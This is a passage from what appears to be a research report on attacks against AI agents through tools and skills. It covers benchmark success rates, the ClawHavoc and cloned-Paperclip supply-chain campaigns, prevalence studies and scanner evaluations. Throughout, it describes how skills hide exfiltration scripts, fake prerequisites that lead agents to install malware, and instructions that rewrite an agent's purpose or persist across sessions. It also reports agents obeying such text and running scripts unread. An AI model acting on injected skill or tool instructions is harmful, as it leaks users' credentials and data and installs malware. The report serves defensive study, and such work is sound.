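None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for hostile text. In nine of the 12 set-ups, the overall attack success rate was between 23.4% and 26.1%. The lowest rates resulted from how the frameworks registered or called tools. Pydantic AI (16.6%) did not allow two tools with the same name, which blocked attacks that reused a legitimate name. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing call, even when the model requested it.

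Set-ups with similar averages can still differ for a particular model or attack. Across the nine similar set-ups, Llama 4 Maverick's success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) found a larger difference in tests of tools whose descriptions change in an update. Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenCode, used the same underlying model and received the new descriptions. Claude Code carried out the added operations in 297 of 300 tasks, and OpenCode carried them out in none. The paper suggests that the prompts and control logic around the model may explain the difference. An update of this kind can also turn an approved server hostile.

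### Skills whose harmful step looks like guidance

An agent can't ignore all of a skill's instructions, as it can those in a letter, so it has to work out which ones are harmful. The wording may not help it do this. For example, the invoice skill might include a step that uploads each paid invoice to an archiving service. The agent should follow that step if the furniture maker has authorized the service, but doing so would leak the invoices if the service belongs to an attacker. Nothing in the skill's folder can establish whether the company has authorized the service.

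*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for hostile instructions in skills, with 23 skills and 202 combinations of an injected instruction and a task. In 76 combinations, the instruction is plainly harmful, such as deleting files or encrypting them for ransom. In the other 126, whether it is harmful depends on the context. For example, a skill for making presentations includes a step that backs up every edited file to an outside server. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in each company's own coding agent (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI).

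For the context-dependent instructions, the system prompt permitted the action in one version, prohibited it in another, and didn't mention it in a third. When it didn't mention the action, agents carried out between 41.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the injected instructions. Not all of these were necessarily failures, because a user might well want backups. The versions with a policy are more informative, since they make the right answer clear. The table gives averages for three models.

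| Policy in the system prompt | Hostile text in the skill's instructions only | Hostile text in its description too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Action prohibited | 26.1% | 43.7% |
| Action permitted | 43.1% | 50.1% |

The prohibition helped, but agents still did what it forbade about a quarter of the time, and they carried out the permitted step less than half the time. The policies should have completely separated the forbidden case from the permitted one, but they moved the average by only 17 percentage points. When the attacker could add a sentence to the description, agents broke the prohibition almost as often as they had followed the instruction with no policy.

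In a single run, the success rate of plainly harmful instructions, which should have been easier to reject, ranged from 8.5% for Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, with Opus 4.5 at 15.9%. Hiding the harmful operation in a script raised the rate from 53.7% to 62.8% for these instructions and from 53.8% to 71.8% for context-dependent ones. In many cases the agent ran the script without reading it.

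### One approval that covers many later actions

The furniture maker approved the invoice skill once, and that approval applies to every later invoice. If the clerk lets the agent run the skill's account checker script without asking each time, she has also approved everything else the script does, including actions it takes only on certain dates or with certain suppliers. A skill can also leave behind a file that another skill later uses.

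In *SkillJect*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested how an attacker could exploit this trust in scripts. They added a harmful script to each of 100 real skills from ClawHub, a public registry. A language model then rewrote each skill's instructions to make running the script look like a normal part of the work, and revised them based on the agent's responses. An attack succeeded if the agent ran the script.

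In Claude Code, the attack succeeded in 97.2% of cases with the model GLM-4.7, 83.8% with GPT-5-mini and 47.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a smaller test with 30 skills and newer models, the rate was 95.8% for DeepSeek-V4-flash but 28.7% for GPT-5.4 and 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Results on OpenClaw, another agent platform, were similar to those in the main test.

In Jia and colleagues' tests, commands written openly into SKILL.md never succeeded. They take this as evidence that crude attacks on skills don't work, but Schmotz and colleagues got over half of their plainly harmful instructions through with text alone. The two groups used different models and wrote their instructions differently, so the 0% success rate probably reflects how blunt these particular commands were. In a fairer comparison, which used the same skills and scripts as *Skill-Inject*, automatically rewriting the instructions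 raised the average success rate from 32.3% to 69.1%, so the way a skill presents a script matters a great deal even when the script stays the same.

The attack also worked beyond the task it was written for. The researchers tested each poisoned skill, unchanged, on 20 further requests to GLM-4.7. The success rate fell from 95–98% to 70–80%, depending on the type of harm. For the furniture maker, a skill written to attack one kind of invoice request could therefore still work when clerks phrase their requests differently.

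When the user told GLM-4.7 to read every script before running it and to refuse harmful ones, the attacks' average success rate fell by about half, from 97.3% to 48.3%. This warning was most effective against scripts that leaked information, where the rate fell from 98% to 10%. For scripts that changed files without permission, the rate fell only to 77%, perhaps because many legitimate scripts also write files.

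These rates apply only after an agent has selected the poisoned skill, and running a script does not always lead to harm, since a sandbox might block its network access. Jia and colleagues also tested malicious skills they had found online, and current agents rejected or ignored all but a small fraction of the harmful instructions. The optimized attacks show what a patient attacker could achieve, not how often a malicious skill from a registry succeeds today.

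### What model developers report

Developers also publish injection results in system cards, the reports on a model's tests that accompany its release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 compares it with other companies' models on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results. An attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

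The same card reports a test of agents that operate a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. That is impressive, but if each scenario were an independent trial, the true attack success rate could still be up to about 2.3% (with 95% confidence). The scenarios also can't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

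Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. But Opus 5.5 also refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated, so resisting injection better doesn't mean a model resists misuse by the person in charge better. Anthropic's *Announcements* reports the release of two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9.

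OpenAI and Google have published fewer results that operators can compare. VentureBeat examined the cards available earlier in 2026 and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave only one score, which covered known attacks on connectors (links between the model and outside services), and that Google had published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. An earlier VentureBeat comparison noted that Google called Gemini 3 more resistant than previous models but gave no absolute success rates. So the best public figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a competitor's report, although an outside firm supplied the test.

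### Why the rates don't form a ranking

The table collects results from these studies and system cards. Where a row has two values in the attempts column, they correspond to the two rates in that row.

| Model | Channel | Attempts allowed | What counted as success | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Outside content, Gray Swan test | 1 / 15 | At least one attack works | 0.2% / 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
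| GPT-5.6 Sol | Outside content, Gray Swan test | 15 | At least one attack works | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Web pages in a browser | 100 per environment | An attack works, as a share of all attacks | 8.0%, or 1.4% with added safeguards | Anthropic |
| GPT-5 | Tool results posing as the user | 1 per case | The workspace shows the attacker's goal achieved | 0.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
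| GPT-5 | Tool manifests | 1 per case | The workspace shows the attacker's goal achieved | 48.9% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Manifest of a tool that is never called | 1 per case, after revision on another model | The agent calls the tool the attacker chose | 84.2% | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mostly tool manifests | 1 per combination | The agent makes a call that serves the attack | 1.5% | Shaikh and Montaruli |
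| GPT-5.5 | Mostly tool manifests | 1 per combination | The agent makes a call that serves the attack | 12.4% | Shaikh and Montaruli |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Skills, plainly harmful instructions | 1 / 5 | The agent carries out the instruction | 42.7% / 72.2% | Schmotz and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Skills, plainly harmful instructions | 1 / 5 | The agent carries out the instruction | 15.9% / 16.7% | Schmotz and colleagues |
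| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Skills with a harmful script | Several rewrites, with feedback | The agent runs the script | 47.0% | Jia and colleagues |

Sorting this table by rate would be misleading. Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice, and its rate is higher for a single attempt through a skill than in the browser test, where the attacker had 100 attempts per environment. The two tests used different channels and counted different things.

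The definition of success can change a result by a factor of eight. Shaikh and Montaruli counted every call that served the attack, which gave an overall rate of 22.9%. If they had counted only the runs in which the secret arrived, the rate would have been 2.8% (255 of 9,215).

An attacker who can try more times is more likely to succeed. If each attempt against Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3%. The measured 2.0% is a little lower, which may be because a few cases are vulnerable and the rest are nearly immune. Real attackers may get far more than 15 attempts, since someone who sends the same e-mail to thousands of companies needs only one of their agents to obey it.

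Attacks also succeed more often against the model they were refined on. In tests by Jia and colleagues, skills refined on GPT-5-mini had an 83.8% success rate against that model, compared with 49.8% for skills refined on GLM-4.7 and reused unchanged. Testing a model only with attacks refined on another can therefore make it look safer than it is.

This problem can also affect comparisons within one test. Another developer evaluated its model, Beam, using Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade. Shade inserts an attack into a recorded agent session and replays the session from that point on the model under test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that replaying a session on a different model can make that model behave unexpectedly, and that Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models. If Shade's attacks work best on Claude, the test would overstate Claude's weakness relative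 to Beam's.

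## How do malicious skills and tools reach agents, and how common are they?

Most of the tests in the previous section began with the malicious skill or tool already installed. Outside a laboratory, an attacker first has to publish it, get a registry to list it and persuade someone to install it. An attacker can also publish a harmless version and make it malicious later.

### The route from publisher to agent

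The operators of skill registries often know little about who publishes on them. ClawHub is the public skill registry of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that many people run on their own computers. Snyk (2026), a firm that sells security software, reported in February that publishing a skill there required only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old. ClawHub didn't review skills or require a digital signature.

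Two skill registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, build their catalogues mainly by crawling public code repositories, so they list skills that nobody submitted. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, found that neither registry vets what it collects, so a listing shows only that a crawler found the files. In a test by the vendor OX Security, nine of 11 tool-server marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it.

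Rapid growth makes manual review harder. In Snyk's data, daily submissions rose from under 50 in mid-January 2026 to over 500 by early February. According to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), ClawHub had fewer than 2,000 skills in January and nearly 50,000 in April.

Installation is a weak point because users may not be able to tell a real skill from an imitation. For example, an engineer at the furniture maker who searches for a well-known invoice skill may find a copy whose publisher's name differs from the real one's by one letter.

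Updates are a weak point because the approval was for an earlier version. The publisher can change the files behind a listing, or have the skill fetch instructions from an outside address each time it runs and change those instructions without touching the listing or the installed folder. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills fetched and ran outside content this way, compared with 21% of the skills it had confirmed as malicious.

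### The ClawHavoc campaign

The security firm Antiy dates the first malicious skill on ClawHub to January 27, 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* counts 28 malicious skills from January 27 to 29 and another 386 from January 31 to February 2. Most of the second wave came from one account, hightower6eu.

On February 1, the security firm Koi disclosed the campaign and named it ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov had audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with help from his OpenClaw agent and validated every finding. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to belong to a single campaign.

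Most of the 335 skills offered features such as cryptocurrency tracking, YouTube summaries and Gmail connections. Another 29 imitated the name of ClawHub's own command-line program to catch people who mistyped it. The skills' professional-looking documentation said they needed a helper program, which was malware. On Macs, it was Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, chat logs and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets.

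Fake prerequisites work well on people who run AI tools. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* points out that they are used to installing extra components, and that the skills' documentation often ran to 500 lines or more. A skill's folder could also look clean. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that many of the skills contained no malicious code and only told the agent to download and run it.

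The remaining six skills in Koi's audit worked differently. Two hid a backdoor inside working code for searching a prediction market, so using the skill as intended gave the attacker control of the computer. Three required a fake authentication tool. One posed as a weather assistant and sent the agent's configuration file to an outside address. That file can hold the keys to paid AI services.

Later reports gave much higher totals. Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages on February 5, while Koi raised its own count to 824 on February 16. The three figures don't trace the growth of one campaign, since the highest came before Koi's update. Koi's count rose as it continued scanning a marketplace that had grown to over 10,700 skills. Antiy searched ClawHub's historical repository, which included packages the registry had already removed. Antiy uses "packages" and "skills" interchangeably. If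 it counted several versions of a skill separately, the number of different skills would be lower than 1,184. It attributed the malicious packages to 12 accounts, two of which had uploaded 90% of them.

The damage is harder to establish than the number of uploads. Tencent reports 247,000 confirmed installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency, but gives no source beside either figure. Antiy reports 14,285 downloads of one account's 60 malicious packages, but that doesn't show how many people or agents went on to install the fake prerequisite.

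### How ClawHub responded

The OpenClaw project said in a February 3 security advisory that its maintainers had removed the malicious skills by hand. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's founder, added a way for users to report skills, and ClawHub began hiding any skill that at least three people had reported. Reports can only help after someone notices a problem, and users are unlikely to notice malware that copies passwords in the background.

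The clean-up was also incomplete. The 60 packages in Antiy's download count were still available on February 5. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill that ClawHub removed on February 3 and a variant that remained active and had nearly 100 installations. PolySwarm reports that the attackers then moved to the comments on ClawHub, posting instructions that led to the same malware.

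ClawHub next began screening skills automatically. It partnered with Google's malware-scanning service, VirusTotal, whose *From Automation to Infection* (2026) had reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills on February 2. ClawHub also used a scanner called ClawScan and blocked downloads of skills flagged as malicious. On June 1, it announced a similar partnership with NVIDIA.

Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, including Koi's. Three of the skills delivered malware that steals data from Macs, and two of these used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the five cases show that screening can fail but not how often.

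The other two skills made money from the agent's ordinary work. One, called money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before answering, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from an outside website, and it was instructed always to use the referral links that came with them. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without editing the skill. In the other, agents put cryptocurrency into the skill operator's wallet. The operator bought a new token at the lowest price before distributing any to the agents.

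OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Disclosure by Liu and colleagues also led to the removal, within 30 days, of 147 of the 157 malicious skills they had confirmed. Removing a skill from a registry doesn't necessarily delete the copies on users' computers, so people who had installed those skills would still have had to find and delete them.

### The cloned skills on skills.sh

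In July 2026, an attacker gained installs for harmless copies of real skills before adding anything malicious to them. The originals came from Paperclip, an AI tool whose developers supply skills with its source code. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2 | The attacker registers a lookalike web address and copies Paperclip's code to a lookalike GitHub organization |
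| July 5 | skills.sh first shows installs of the copied skills, which are still identical to the originals |
| July 6 | The attacker adds malicious code to the copied program, but leaves the skills unchanged |
| July 11 | The attacker adds a malicious setup guide to the skills, and six of them together show 46,600 installs on the registry's trending list |
| August 1 | Zenity finds the skills, which are still trending and show over 1.7 million installs |
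| August 2 | Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, remove the skills and repositories |

The setup guide contained instructions for the agent to download and run a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, then sent what it found to the attacker. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. Because skills load in stages, an agent would open the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Several skills referred the agent to another skill that contained the guide, so even a skill without the harmful command could lead the agent to it.

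The attacker also tried to influence which sources agents trusted. In the skills, the attacker called the malicious copy of Paperclip the only supported version and warned against the genuine package. The skills described skills.sh as the "source of truth" for skills, which made the attacker's own listing seem authoritative.

The delay undermined two common safeguards, review and install counts. A reviewer who approved the skills on July 5 would have been right about the files at the time, but users received different ones a week later. The install count partly reflected the clean version. A user who installed the clean version and kept it would have avoided the malicious guide, which is one argument for version pinning.

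Zenity doesn't know how many victims there were. It warns that the 1.7 million total counts installations rather than people, and adds up the counters of related skills. Some individual skills showed nearly 300,000 installs. If everyone had installed the same six skills together, for example, 1.7 million installs would represent about 283,000 installations of the set, and anyone who reinstalled it, or had an automated system do so, would be counted more than once. Some installs also predate July 11, and an agent that never opened the setup guide might not have run the malware.

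The same attacker was less successful on PyPI, which is older than skills.sh and is the main public registry for Python packages. Security researchers spotted one malicious package there within two hours on July 13 and another within an hour on July 20, while the malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days. This was only one campaign, so it doesn't establish that PyPI is safer in general.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity also found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour, along with hundreds of reserved but empty package names that attackers could use later. Users who installed the Paperclip copies have to remove them manually.

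### What the prevalence studies counted

Estimates of how many skills are dangerous range from well under 1% to over a third. The highest estimates include skills with any security weakness, while the lowest include only those that researchers confirmed behave maliciously. Several estimates come from firms that sell protection against the risk they measure.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) covers the two crawled registries, as do Liu and colleagues, and the table uses the rate they cite for that paper. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, covers ClawHub. OX Security's November 2026 report, *Plug and Pray*, covers skills, tool servers and conventional software packages, and Infosecurity Magazine summarizes its results.

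| Study | Sample | Method | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Automated detection | A potential vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills from the same registries | Automated scan, then a sandbox run and manual review of suspects | Confirmed malicious behaviour | 157 skills (0.16%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh | Automated scan | Any security flaw | 1,467 skills (36.8%) |
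| Snyk | The same skills | Automated scan and human review | A confirmed malicious payload | 76 skills (1.9%) |
| Koi, February 1 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Audit with an AI agent, findings validated by a researcher | A malicious skill | 341 skills (11.9%) |
| Koi, February 16 | Over 10,700 skills on ClawHub | Continued scanning | A malicious skill | 824 skills (about 7.7%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 skills on ClawHub | Audit against a standard list of AI security risks | A likely malicious skill | 49 skills (1.9%) |
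| OX Security, in Infosecurity Magazine | 542,207 software components, including skills and tool servers | Tracking of suspicious components, July to October 2026 | Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 26% of flagged skills |

### Why the rates differ so much

A vulnerable skill is not necessarily malicious. An invoice skill that stores a password carelessly is vulnerable because someone could exploit the mistake. It would be malicious if its author had written it to steal the password. This difference largely explains why *Agent Skills in the Wild* found that 26.1% of skills were vulnerable while Liu and colleagues, using the same two registries, found that 0.16% were malicious.

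In Liu and colleagues' study, fewer than 4% of the skills flagged as suspicious were confirmed as malicious. Their scan looked for 14 patterns associated with attacks, such as reading stored credentials or sending data to an outside address, and flagged 4,287 skills. They ran each one in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and monitored its network traffic and the files it opened. Of these, 762 showed at least one warning sign during the run, and 157 proved malicious. Some flagged behaviour may be harmless, such as reading a stored key to set up a paid service.

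The 0.16% is probably an underestimate, because the researchers didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched none of their patterns, and each run lasted at most 60 seconds. A skill that waited for a particular date could have passed, as the Paperclip copies could have if the test had taken place before July 11.

Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills in its report. The headline describes 1,467 "malicious payloads", but that is the number of skills with any security flaw, including exposed passwords and access to untrusted web pages.

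The measured rate also depends heavily on the registry and on whether a large campaign was active when researchers collected their sample. Excluding the 335 ClawHavoc skills from Koi's first audit leaves six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, close to the 0.19% that Liu and colleagues found for skillsmp.com. A single actor was responsible for 54.1% of the confirmed malicious skills in Liu and colleagues' own count.

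ClawHub's clean-up on February 3 probably explains part of the gap between Koi's 11.9% and Snyk's 1.9%. Koi published its audit before the clean-up, and Snyk dates its sample to February 5. The samples also differ in source, because Snyk included skills.sh. Unit 42 reports that Bitdefender, another security vendor, found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks.

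Samples of flagged skills can't give an overall rate. OX found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 26% of the skills it flagged, not in 26% of all skills. Calculating the overall share would also require knowing how many skills OX flagged and how many it examined.

The share of listed skills that are unsafe also doesn't equal a user's risk of installing one. Snyk found critical flaws in 13.4% of the skills and claims that someone who installed a skill in the previous month had a 13% chance of getting one with such a flaw, which would be true only if people chose skills at random. Snyk's scanner found no critical problems in the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh, although Snyk had tuned it to avoid false alarms on popular skills. The Paperclip copies later showed that a trending skill can be malicious.

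### Do malicious skills contain prompt injection?

Researchers also disagree about what malicious skills contain. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found almost no prompt injection. Only 12 of the skills (1.7%) tried to change the agent's goals, identity, safety rules, priorities or answers. Snyk, by contrast, reports prompt injection in 91% of its confirmed malicious skills.

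The difference more likely comes from how the two studies classify a fake prerequisite than from separate samples. Their samples overlap, since both examined skills named moltbookagent and publish-dist, for example, and both included the wave of fake prerequisites on ClawHub. Guo and colleagues found a fake prerequisite in 607 of their 703 skills and generally counted these cases as malware delivery. Snyk's definition of prompt injection covers hidden or deceptive instructions outside a skill's stated purpose. In its example scan of a skill that imitates ClawHub's own program, the prerequisite triggers the prompt-injection warning.

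Applying Snyk's label to Guo and colleagues' sample brings the results close together. If all 607 fake prerequisites count as prompt injection, prompt injection's share is 86.3%. Adding the 12 skills that target the agent itself could raise it to at most 88.1%, close to Snyk's 91%. The comparison is approximate because Snyk might not label every fake prerequisite as prompt injection. Even so, it suggests that the two studies covered much the same attacks under different names.

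Guo and colleagues aren't fully consistent on this point either. When they explain how attacks move into skills, their example of prompt injection is a Google Workspace skill with a fake prerequisite that tells the agent to download a program. The agent treats the instruction as legitimate and complies. In their counts, however, they classify this kind of skill mainly as malware delivery.

Both labels are partly justified. In the case Antiy describes, a person reads the documentation and runs the command, so the attacker has deceived the user, not the model. If the agent reads the same text and runs the command itself, the text works as prompt injection, since an invoice skill has no authority to install malware. A count based only on the skill's files can't separate the two cases.

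Definitions explain less of the difference between Guo and colleagues' results and OX's. OX's 26% is far from both 1.7% and 91%, and Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give the exact definition behind it. OX also collected its data from July to October, after ClawHub had removed most of the ClawHavoc skills. Guo and colleagues began with known incidents and searched for more skills by the same authors, which favours large campaigns. Two accounts supplied 81% of their sample. The lower share in their study could therefore reflect the sample as well as the label.

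OX also found that none of the flagged skills ran code at installation, while 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning. This contrast is less dramatic than it sounds because a skill is a folder that the agent uses later, so its code normally runs during a task. The flagged skills could still have contained malicious code. OX's finding that 44% contained instructions to send data out is more informative, though some legitimate skills also send data to outside services.

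Guo and colleagues' sample includes some attacks on the agent itself, though they are uncommon. One skill, project-init, changed the agent's settings so that every later session would fetch and run the attacker's code. Another tried to rewrite the agent's purpose and make it spread the same instructions to other agents. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) also reports skills that alter what an agent does in later sessions.

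### Tool servers without a known owner or visible code

For tool servers, OX's report focuses on whether anyone can check who runs them and what they do. It found a source owner for only 70% of tool servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry. It also found that 67% of the servers ran on infrastructure the publisher controlled, so outsiders couldn't verify the code in use.

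Infosecurity Magazine doesn't make clear whether these shares cover all the tool servers OX examined or only the ones it flagged. If they cover only flagged servers, they are weak evidence about the average tool server. The 82% reported as malicious in their first observed version can't sensibly be a share of all tool servers, so it's plausible that the other two shares also cover only flagged ones.

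The furniture maker's mail server may well be one of the tools whose code outsiders can't inspect, since companies routinely run their services on their own computers and keep the code private. The engineers can read the tool manifest and test how the server responds, but they can't confirm that it doesn't keep copies of the company's e-mail. Even if the mail firm publishes some source code, the engineers have no direct way to check that the server runs that version.

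A named owner is useful mainly because the company can investigate them or hold them responsible. But the skills.sh attacker used a named GitHub organization to impersonate Paperclip, so an owner's name is weak evidence unless the company can confirm that the owner is who it claims to be.

Given the 82% figure, most of the malicious tool servers OX found were probably malicious from the start. At most 18% turned malicious after OX first observed them, though the true share of delayed attacks could be higher because some servers might have been harmless before OX started watching them. Comparing new versions with old ones would not help with a server that was malicious from the start, since it never had a clean version. The comparison may be impossible for a remote server that changes later, because the publisher can replace the code without giving users a new file to examine.

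## Can a skill or tool be checked before installation?

Checking skills before installation can catch many malicious ones. But every detector in the published tests either misses some malicious skills or flags some harmless ones. Because harmless skills are so much more common, most alarms are likely to be false.

A detector, or scanner, is a program that examines a skill's folder and labels the skill malicious or harmless. Its recall is the share of malicious skills it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills it flags.

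### What each kind of check can see

Suppose the invoice skill's account checker also sends each invoice to an outside server. The furniture maker could look for the problem in four ways.

Pattern rules search the files for text that often appears in attacks, such as the location of a password file or a command that downloads a program. A rule could find the line in the script that sends the invoice, but it would also flag legitimate skills that send files. Rules are fast, and the rule-based detector in *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scored 142 skill files a second.

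A language model can read the files and judge whether sending invoices out fits the skill's stated purpose. But the skill's author wrote those files, and *MalSkills* warns that instructions or innocent-sounding descriptions in them can mislead the model. The verdict also depends on which model is used. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard with five models in *From Instructions to Exploits*, and the scanner's recall ranged from 61.5% to 94.0%.

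Program analysis traces how data moves through a program. For skills, it has to cover prose as well as code. Zhao and colleagues' detector, SCS, does this in four steps:

1. A language model translates each instruction in SKILL.md into simple program statements, using a fixed list of operations such as reading a file or sending data.
2. SCS joins these statements to the skill's scripts in one graph, which shows where each operation gets its data.
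3. It labels each piece of data by how trustworthy its origin is, how sensitive it is and what kind of operation produced it, and carries the labels through the graph.
4. Fixed rules report dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data reaching an operation that sends it out.

In Zhao and colleagues' main example, a presentation skill much like the one in *Skill-Inject* has the agent run a backup script that sends each edited file to an outside server. The instruction looks routine and the script could be an ordinary upload, so the leak shows up only when the two are considered together. Two rule-based detectors labelled this skill harmless, while SCS flagged it with every model.

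However, the translation step can introduce errors. SCS correctly translated 92.5% to 94.5% of 400 sample instructions, depending on the model. If errors were independent, SCS would translate every instruction in a 10-instruction skill correctly only about half the time, though many mistakes wouldn't change the verdict.

The fourth method is to run the skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment with fake passwords, and record which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. This can reveal what a script does regardless of how the skill describes it, but only if the harmful part runs during the test. Sandboxing works less well for attacks written as instructions. When Guo and colleagues ran malicious skills in a sandbox to build their benchmark, MalSkillBench, successful code attacks left a median of seven matching traces in the system's records. Pure prompt injections left none, so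 a language model had to judge the agent's reply.

These methods work less well on a remote tool, because the furniture maker has no code to analyse or run. The detector results below are for skills and don't show how well anyone can check a tool server.

### How Guo and colleagues built MalSkillBench

MalSkillBench contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Only 703 of the malicious skills come from real attacks, most of which use fake prerequisites. Another 27 come from the test suites of existing scanners. The researchers generated the other 3,214 to cover attacks that are rare in registries.

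The candidate attacks covered 108 combinations of where an attack sits (in code, in instructions or split between them), what it does, and how it is inserted into the skill. For each combination, a language model with its safety refusals removed wrote attacks into copies of harmless skills. A coding agent ran each candidate in a sandbox. If the expected behaviour didn't appear, the model received feedback and tried again, up to three times. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. Two researchers reviewed a sample of 300 and agreed with every label.

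Guo and colleagues call the benchmark "runtime-verified", a term that is slightly too strong for prompt injection. They kept a skill if the agent either followed the injected instruction or recognized and refused it, so some of these skills may contain an attack that never worked on the test agent. The skills are still acceptable for testing whether a scanner can spot hostile text, but their inclusion doesn't show that each one would harm a user.

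The harmless skills were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub, and all had passed the registry's security screening. Popular skills are a demanding test because they often install programs or use passwords for legitimate reasons. However, ClawHub's screening uses VirusTotal, which is also one of the detectors being compared. VirusTotal's very low false-positive rate may be partly due to the registry having already removed skills that VirusTotal flagged.

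### Which detectors did best

Guo and colleagues tested nine skill scanners in 12 configurations. The table shows five of these, with false-positive rates calculated from the number of harmless skills each one flagged.

| Detector | Main method | Recall, all 3,944 malicious skills | Recall, 703 real ones | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | At least 92% | 23.4% |
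| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Many malware scanners | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

The detectors that used a language model found most of the malicious skills but flagged between 15% and 37% of the harmless ones. Snyk's scanner and VirusTotal raised few false alarms but missed most of the malicious skills in the full set.

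VirusTotal did much better on the real skills because 87% of them deliver malware through an outside program. It caught 99.3% of those, but only 9.1% of the real skills that steal passwords or keys. Its 87.9% detection rate on the real skills therefore mostly measures how well it recognizes one kind of campaign. The full set instead gives rare attacks far more weight than they have in any registry. An operator should look at the results on both sets, but neither predicts what the next campaign will look like.

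The paper's abstract says that the strongest detector "collapses" on prompt injection, but its results show that Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of these attacks. The description better fits scanners such as AI-Infra-Guard, whose recall fell from 99.2% for attacks in code to 74.8% for prompt injection, and Cisco's scanner without a language model, whose recall fell from 46.9% to 18.7%.

Adding more scanners doesn't necessarily help. Guo and colleagues paired scanners for ordinary software packages with prompt-injection filters. When either tool could flag a skill on its own, the pairs that caught the most malicious skills also flagged nearly every harmless one. When both tools had to agree, the pairs with the fewest false alarms caught 5% or less of the malicious skills. Adding such tools to Sentry's scanner didn't improve its overall score either.

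### Four more detectors and their test sets

SkillsMetric, MalSkills, SkillLite and SCS come from research papers that each tested a new detector.

| Detector | Test set | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsMetric | 266 malicious skills made for the test, 2,000 harmless | 62.4% | About 4.8% |
| *MalSkills* | 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills from ClawHub | 92% | 5% |
| SkillLite | MalSkillBench | 86.9% | 5.1% |
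| SkillLite | SkillTrustBench, 2,863 malicious and 1,643 harmless | 96.1% | 5.0% |
| SkillLite | 157 real malicious skills confirmed by Liu and colleagues, 299 harmless | 73.7% | 4.8% |
| SCS | 117 malicious, 117 harmless, average over five models | 95.2% | About 24% |

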